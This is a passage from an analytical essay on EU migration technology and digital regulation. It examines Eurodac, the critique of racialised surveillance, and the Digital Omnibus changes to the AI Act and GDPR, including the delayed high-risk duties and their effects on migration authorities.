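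EDRi's remedy would also help Lina less against governments than against companies. The GDPR's system of a single lead regulator for cross-border cases does not cover public authorities, which answer to the regulator in their own country. Keeping Lina's fingerprints in Eurodac nine years after her application would normally be legal, because the retention period is ten years. Better enforcement could lead to penalties for a leak or an unlawful transfer, but only lawmakers can shorten that period.

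### Techno-solutionism

Critics use the term "techno-solutionism" for the belief that technology can solve political or social problems. The coalition made this criticism in the April 2024 statement without using the word. It argued that spending on border technology serves an "already harmful system", benefits security companies and pushes people onto more dangerous routes, while safe and regular ways to reach Europe remain scarce. In its interview with the European AI & Society Fund, the coalition asked for human mobility to be "met with care, not surveillance".

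Eurodac is a good test of the criticism because the problem behind it is a political dispute over which countries should take responsibility for asylum seekers. The database does its technical job well. In 2025 it detected more than 210,000 cases in which an asylum seeker was already registered in another EU country, according to Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe*. Euractiv adds that detecting these cases doesn't settle which country should handle them, and southern European countries, where most migrants arrive, are unhappy with the arrangement. About four months after the Pact took effect, Eikmanns (2026), in *Gemeinsames Europäisches Asylsystem*, judged that the reform had failed and described a weak EU in which everyone was blocking everyone else.

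Better detection has not settled the dispute. Eurodac still has a use, because a country that wants to transfer an asylum seeker needs evidence of where they were first registered. Lawmakers also adopted it alongside new rules on responsibility and did not present it as a solution on its own. The criticism is stronger when applied to Eurodac's additional uses, such as police searches, which do not help countries share responsibility.

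### Accurate systems and racialised surveillance

People are racialised when others treat them as members of a different and usually inferior race. Racialised surveillance falls more heavily on them, whether the authorities use race openly or rely on a proxy such as nationality. The coalition wrote in Access Now's *Protect Not Surveil* that the AI Act had enabled more "racialised and discriminatory surveillance".

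Algorithmic bias is a skew in a system's results, as when face recognition misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than others. Engineers can reduce it with better data or design. Racialised surveillance is a different problem because it also depends on whom the authorities watch, so it can continue after engineers have removed every error.

Suppose two people with no criminal record each leave a fingerprint at the scene of a serious crime. One is an EU citizen and the other is a refugee registered in Eurodac. The police search Eurodac with a matcher that never makes a mistake, and identify the refugee but not the citizen. An audit of error rates would find nothing wrong, even though the police can identify refugees as a group more easily than citizens. If most of those refugees belong to racialised groups, the burden falls mostly on racialised people.

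No article has turned up in which Domínguez de Olazábal applies tech colonialism or racial capitalism to European borders, nor one on securitisation, the process of treating a political issue as a security threat. *When data never dies* says that data protection is "about power", but it blames slow regulators and large companies and does not mention colonialism or race. The argument below therefore reconstructs the coalition's case, not hers. It starts with the treatment of migration as a security threat, then covers the extra data that migrants must give and how that burden is distributed by race, and concludes that greater accuracy would not remove the harm.

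The coalition wrote that European policymakers approach migration "mainly as a security issue". Police access to Eurodac and the security flag support this, but "mainly" is too strong for Eurodac, which is first of all a tool of immigration control. The preamble to the Regulation also gives reasons unrelated to crime, such as family reunification and preventing people from applying for asylum in several countries. In the same preamble, the European Union concedes that police access goes beyond Eurodac's original purpose and that the people registered "are not presumed to have committed" serious crimes, and it responds by citing the limits on police searches.

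**Migrants must give more data than citizens.** This is the best-supported step. EU citizens give fingerprints for passports and identity cards, but no central EU database holds those prints for police to search. Officials justify the difference by saying that many asylum seekers and irregular migrants have no documents, so authorities need another way to identify them. The 210,000 matches show that the need is real. It justifies comparing fingerprints when someone applies for asylum, but it is a weaker reason for letting police search the same fingerprints years later.

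**The burden falls along racial lines.** The evidence for this claim is the thinnest. A white Russian who applies for asylum goes into Eurodac just as a Black Eritrean does. The database does not record race, and the Regulation does not require eu-LISA to break its statistics down by nationality, so official figures are unlikely to show whether the claim is true. One exemption invites suspicion, because people who have temporary protection due to the war in Ukraine stay out of Eurodac, while those who receive it in a future crisis will go in from 2029. Lawmakers explained that a separate platform for exchanging the Ukrainians' data already existed. That reason is plausible, but the two groups are still treated differently. Racial profiling is more likely in the street, where officers choose whom to stop. The coalition expected it to increase with the 2024 reform of the Schengen Borders Code,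 the EU's rules on border checks. Testing this would require records of whom police stop and why.

**Greater accuracy would remove only some of the harm.** A better matcher would wrongly link fewer people to someone else's record, and according to the Regulation's preamble, faster identification should shorten the time people spend in detention before deportation. Officials can still use a correct match to send someone back to a country they had good reason to leave, or to deport them. Measuring the matcher's accuracy cannot settle whether this is harmful, because officials would call it the proper enforcement of asylum law, while the coalition regards the law itself as the source of the harm.

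## Simplification or deregulation: the AI Act after adoption

The European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as a simplification of EU digital law, but Domínguez de Olazábal calls it deregulation. She makes this case in four texts, one of them co-written, and in an interview. These are the best evidence of her views on AI regulation. Her description fits the Commission's plans for data protection better than the AI Act amendment that lawmakers adopted in July 2026, because they rejected or narrowed some of the changes she had criticised. But they postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which gives migration authorities longer to use AI without the Act's safeguards. She does not discuss migration policy in any of these texts.

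### Her case against the Omnibus

The Omnibus has two main parts: one amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR, several data-sharing laws, and the ePrivacy rules, which also cover access to people's devices.

Shortly before the announcement, she analysed a draft of the data part in a briefing for EDRi, *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk* (2025). Under the draft, data would be personal only for an organisation that could identify the individual. Companies could train AI on personal data without consent under "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their needs against people's rights. An organisation could refuse someone's request to see their own data if it suspected a motive other than data protection. It would have to report only high-risk data breaches, and within 96 hours instead of 72.

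She wrote about the AI Act the day after the announcement, in an op-ed for the news site Context, *Europe is dismantling its digital rights from within* (2025). She objected that the Commission wanted to delay oversight, let developers exempt their own systems "with limited accountability" and make sensitive data easier to use for training. She expected the changes to hurt people already exposed to surveillance, such as monitored workers and "minoritised communities disproportionately flagged by predictive systems".

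Her most detailed criticism of automated decisions is in *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework*, a March 2026 interview with a payments industry site. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only in a few situations, such as when they are necessary for a contract. In her reading, the Commission would judge necessity by how a company had designed its service. A lender that had built its business around automatic scoring could then call the scoring necessary, even if a person could do it.

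On 1 April 2026, Domínguez de Olazábal and Chiara Casati, EDRi's communications and media officer, published *How Europe's Digital Omnibus Could Gut Privacy Protections* in Tech Policy Press. EDRi republished it that month as *Europe shouldn't "move fast and break things" with fundamental rights*. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati write that a person who reviews an algorithm's loan decisions may end up merely approving them.

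All these objections concern companies' discretion. She calls the package deregulation mainly because it would give companies more say over whether data is personal, whether a request is legitimate and whether an AI system is risky, and would leave the people affected with less information to challenge those decisions.

In her essay for Agenda Pública, which EDRi translated as *Fewer rules, more innovation?* (2026), she argues that Europe lags in technology because its market is fragmented, it depends on foreign infrastructure, and growing companies struggle to raise money. She thinks weakening rights will not fix these problems and will mostly help large platforms, which have the data and the lawyers to exploit looser rules.

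The first claim is plausible but limited, since regulation could slow companies down even if it isn't the main cause of the lag. Whether the second holds depends on what is changed. Replacing a clear rule with a vague one favours companies with large legal departments, but cutting a form can favour small companies, because filling it in costs them more relative to their size.

### The Commission's answer

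Ana Gallego, the Commission's Director-General for Justice and Consumers, told Agenda Pública that the Commission was not deregulating but "learning to regulate better". According to Domínguez de Olazábal's account of the interview, Gallego said the core of the rights remained intact and the Commission was reviewing only procedures, administrative burdens and formalities. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, made the more practical argument to Puggioni (2026), in *Q&A*, that companies had asked for less uncertainty.

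Domínguez de Olazábal replied that transparency and accountability mechanisms "are not formalities", because individuals, authorities and competitors need them to find out what is happening. She accepted that some burdens could be reviewed, but argued that small adjustments add up and that the Omnibus is part of a series of packages that also weaken rules on corporate responsibility and the environment.

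Her reply works well against the proposed definition of personal data, which determines when the GDPR applies rather than setting a procedure. It works less well as a general rule, because a company may have to give several authorities the same information about one cyberattack, and a single report could serve them all without hiding anything.

She and EDRi also object to how the Commission prepared the package. According to EDRi, the Commission held selected "reality check" meetings that industry dominated, and produced no proper impact assessment. This leaves the Commission with little evidence for its claim that protection would stay the same, though it does not prove that the changes are deregulatory.

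### Telling the two apart

An unsigned EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), distinguishes real simplification from deregulation. Real simplification helps people exercise their rights, helps organisations understand their duties and supports regulators. Deregulation expands exceptions, weakens safeguards and gives companies and public authorities more discretion. But one change can do both, as when a shorter form saves a company time and gives the public less information.

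Under a stricter test, a change is simplification if it makes a rule easier to follow without altering whom the rule protects, what it substantively requires, or how well outsiders can check compliance. It is deregulation if it reduces any of these. Deregulation can still be sensible, because the burden of some duties outweighs their benefits.

Postponing a deadline is deregulation for as long as the delay lasts, because nobody has to comply in the meantime. There may still be a good reason for it. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce them. Waiting for the standards could eventually make compliance clearer, but Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati point out that by then the systems may be widely used and hard to remove.

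The Commission also wanted to remove a registration duty. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is on the high-risk list, but must then register the system in an EU database. If this duty were removed, the provider would still have to document its reasons, but outsiders might never learn that there was a decision to question. Removing it would therefore be deregulation, even though it looks like a cut in paperwork.

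The narrower definition of personal data is the clearest case, because people lose all their GDPR rights over data that no longer counts as personal. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati give the example of a company that records only that "User123" looked at a pair of shoes. The company may not know who User123 is, but an advertiser with other data might. The Commission defended the change as following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. If so, it would only write existing law into the GDPR, which would be simplification. Domínguez de Olazábal argued that it would go further, replacing an objective definition with one that depended on what each company claimed it could do. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides.

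One proposal, "privacy signals", would let people refuse tracking once in their browser instead of on every website. Domínguez de Olazábal called this "good news", but wanted the signals to be binding immediately and criticised an exemption for media companies.

### What became law

Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. In a statement published by Amnesty International, nine organisations, including EDRi, asked lawmakers to reject the deal. Lawmakers adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July.

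| What she criticised | What lawmakers decided |
|---|---|
| Delaying the high-risk duties | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Ending registration of systems whose providers exempt them | Rejected, but providers give less information |
| Making sensitive data easier to use | Adopted for finding and correcting bias, under strict conditions |
| Extending lighter duties to mid-sized companies | Adopted, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines |

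The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Annex III duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, sixteen months earlier. The Commission had proposed the new dates only as the latest possible ones, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. Lawmakers made them fixed, which gives companies more certainty but rules out an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner.

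Her warning about registration helped identify a real problem, though she described it more accurately in the interview than in the op-ed. The Act had allowed providers to exempt their systems since 2024, so they did not "gain the ability" to do so. The Commission wanted to let them do it without telling the public. Lawmakers kept the register but deleted two items from the entry: the summary of why the provider considers the system low-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available.

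Her prediction about sensitive data was too broad for the AI part of the Omnibus. Any provider or deployer of AI may now use such data to look for bias, whereas previously only providers of high-risk systems could. But the use must be "strictly necessary", other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The change does not generally permit training models on biometrics. The data part of the Omnibus contains a wider exception, which lawmakers have not yet adopted.

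Deregulation is also an incomplete description of the final law, because lawmakers added the two bans on sexual material described earlier and gave the Commission's AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies. Those powers mainly cover the developers of general-purpose models and very large online platforms, so they will rarely matter at a border.

### What the delay means for migration

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, except for the two new ones, which apply from 2 December 2026. The delay concerns the high-risk uses, which include most of the border technology that the coalition wanted to ban. Until December 2027, the Act does not require an authority to assess how a visa risk score affects fundamental rights before using it, or the provider to design it for human oversight. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

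For some systems, the effect of the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. High-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin are exempt until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. Postponing the start therefore gives authorities more time to introduce systems that qualify for this exemption.

If an interior ministry starts using a voice analysis tool in visa interviews in November 2027, the tool does not have to comply until August 2030. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day of use. A ministry that introduces a new tool in January 2028 must comply immediately. This gives authorities and their suppliers a reason to put systems into use before the cutoff.

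The exemption covers a whole model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before December 2027 can keep selling the same model to other ministries afterwards, as long as it does not change the design.

Lawmakers also changed how equality bodies and similar authorities get documents under the Act. These bodies must now ask the authority that supervises AI products, which can obtain the documents from the provider or the user. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The change could add a step for a body investigating discrimination in border checks, although the supervising authority must act "without undue delay".

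The shorter registration entry matters less in migration than in other areas, because migration systems are registered in a closed part of the database, where the public could not have read the deleted items anyway.

Domínguez de Olazábal raises none of these points. Her published examples of automated decisions are mostly about loans, jobs and public services. She comes closest to migration in the briefing, where she cites data breaches at the British defence ministry. One of them exposed nearly 19,000 Afghans who had worked with British forces and were seeking refuge. She uses the case to argue for strict breach reporting, not to criticise asylum policy. It is an imperfect example because the government kept the breach secret under a court order, and a stricter reporting deadline might not have changed that.

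EDRi's unsigned July article listed "migration procedures" among the areas where high-risk AI affects people. Amnesty International's *EU Simplification* (2025) was more direct about migration, arguing that the Act already failed people on the move and that the Commission preferred helping companies to closing the gaps.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission also influences the Act by publishing guidelines on how to interpret it. The guidelines do not bind courts and cannot add or remove a ban. The Commission issued guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025, the month the first bans took effect, and draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026.

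In migration, the first set of guidelines could affect only how far the existing bans reach, for example by interpreting when a crime prediction rests "solely" on profiling. It could not extend the ban on emotion recognition to asylum interviews. The high-risk guidelines matter more in practice because authorities and suppliers will use them to decide whether a border tool needs safeguards. The Commission's published examples show that this can depend on small differences, such as whether software assesses an applicant's speech or only transcribes it.

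EDRi's newsletter of 5 February 2025 included a demand that the guidelines "should center human rights", according to a page listing EDRi's publications. No detailed demands by #ProtectNotSurveil on either set of guidelines have been found, nor any comment by Domínguez de Olazábal. In July 2026 EDRi complained that the EU had reopened the Act instead of supporting it with guidance, resources and enforcement. The amendment supports this complaint to some extent, since lawmakers gave late guidance as one reason for the delay. The Commission was responsible for much of that guidance, so it asked for more time partly because its own work was late.

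### Data protection in late 2026

The data part has moved more slowly. In June 2026 a group of member states led by Germany and Poland blocked a compromise. EDRi reported that some governments and companies wanted to slow the file down because they found the text too protective. The Commission was also dissatisfied, and Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath complained that governments were reducing its ambitions, according to Agence Europe.

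Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They had dropped the narrower version by February, as Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure* reported. They also kept the separate ePrivacy framework but added situations in which websites can use cookies without consent. On these two points, governments moved towards Domínguez de Olazábal's position.

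*AI* (2026), a response by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems founded, says the text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati had warned in April that the Commission's proposal could create such a presumption. People could still object to the use of their data, but noyb argues that this is not a new safeguard because they already have that right. The Council says it has added protections for sensitive data used in AI and in biometric verification.

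For migrants, the rules on access to data may matter more than the rules on training AI. Lawyers can use access requests to find out what an immigration authority holds on a client. Under the draft that Domínguez de Olazábal analysed, an authority might have refused such a request on the grounds that its real purpose was to fight a deportation. Member states still want to make it easier to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, so the effect on migrants will depend largely on how the final text defines those words. Negotiations on that text can begin only once Parliament has agreed its position.
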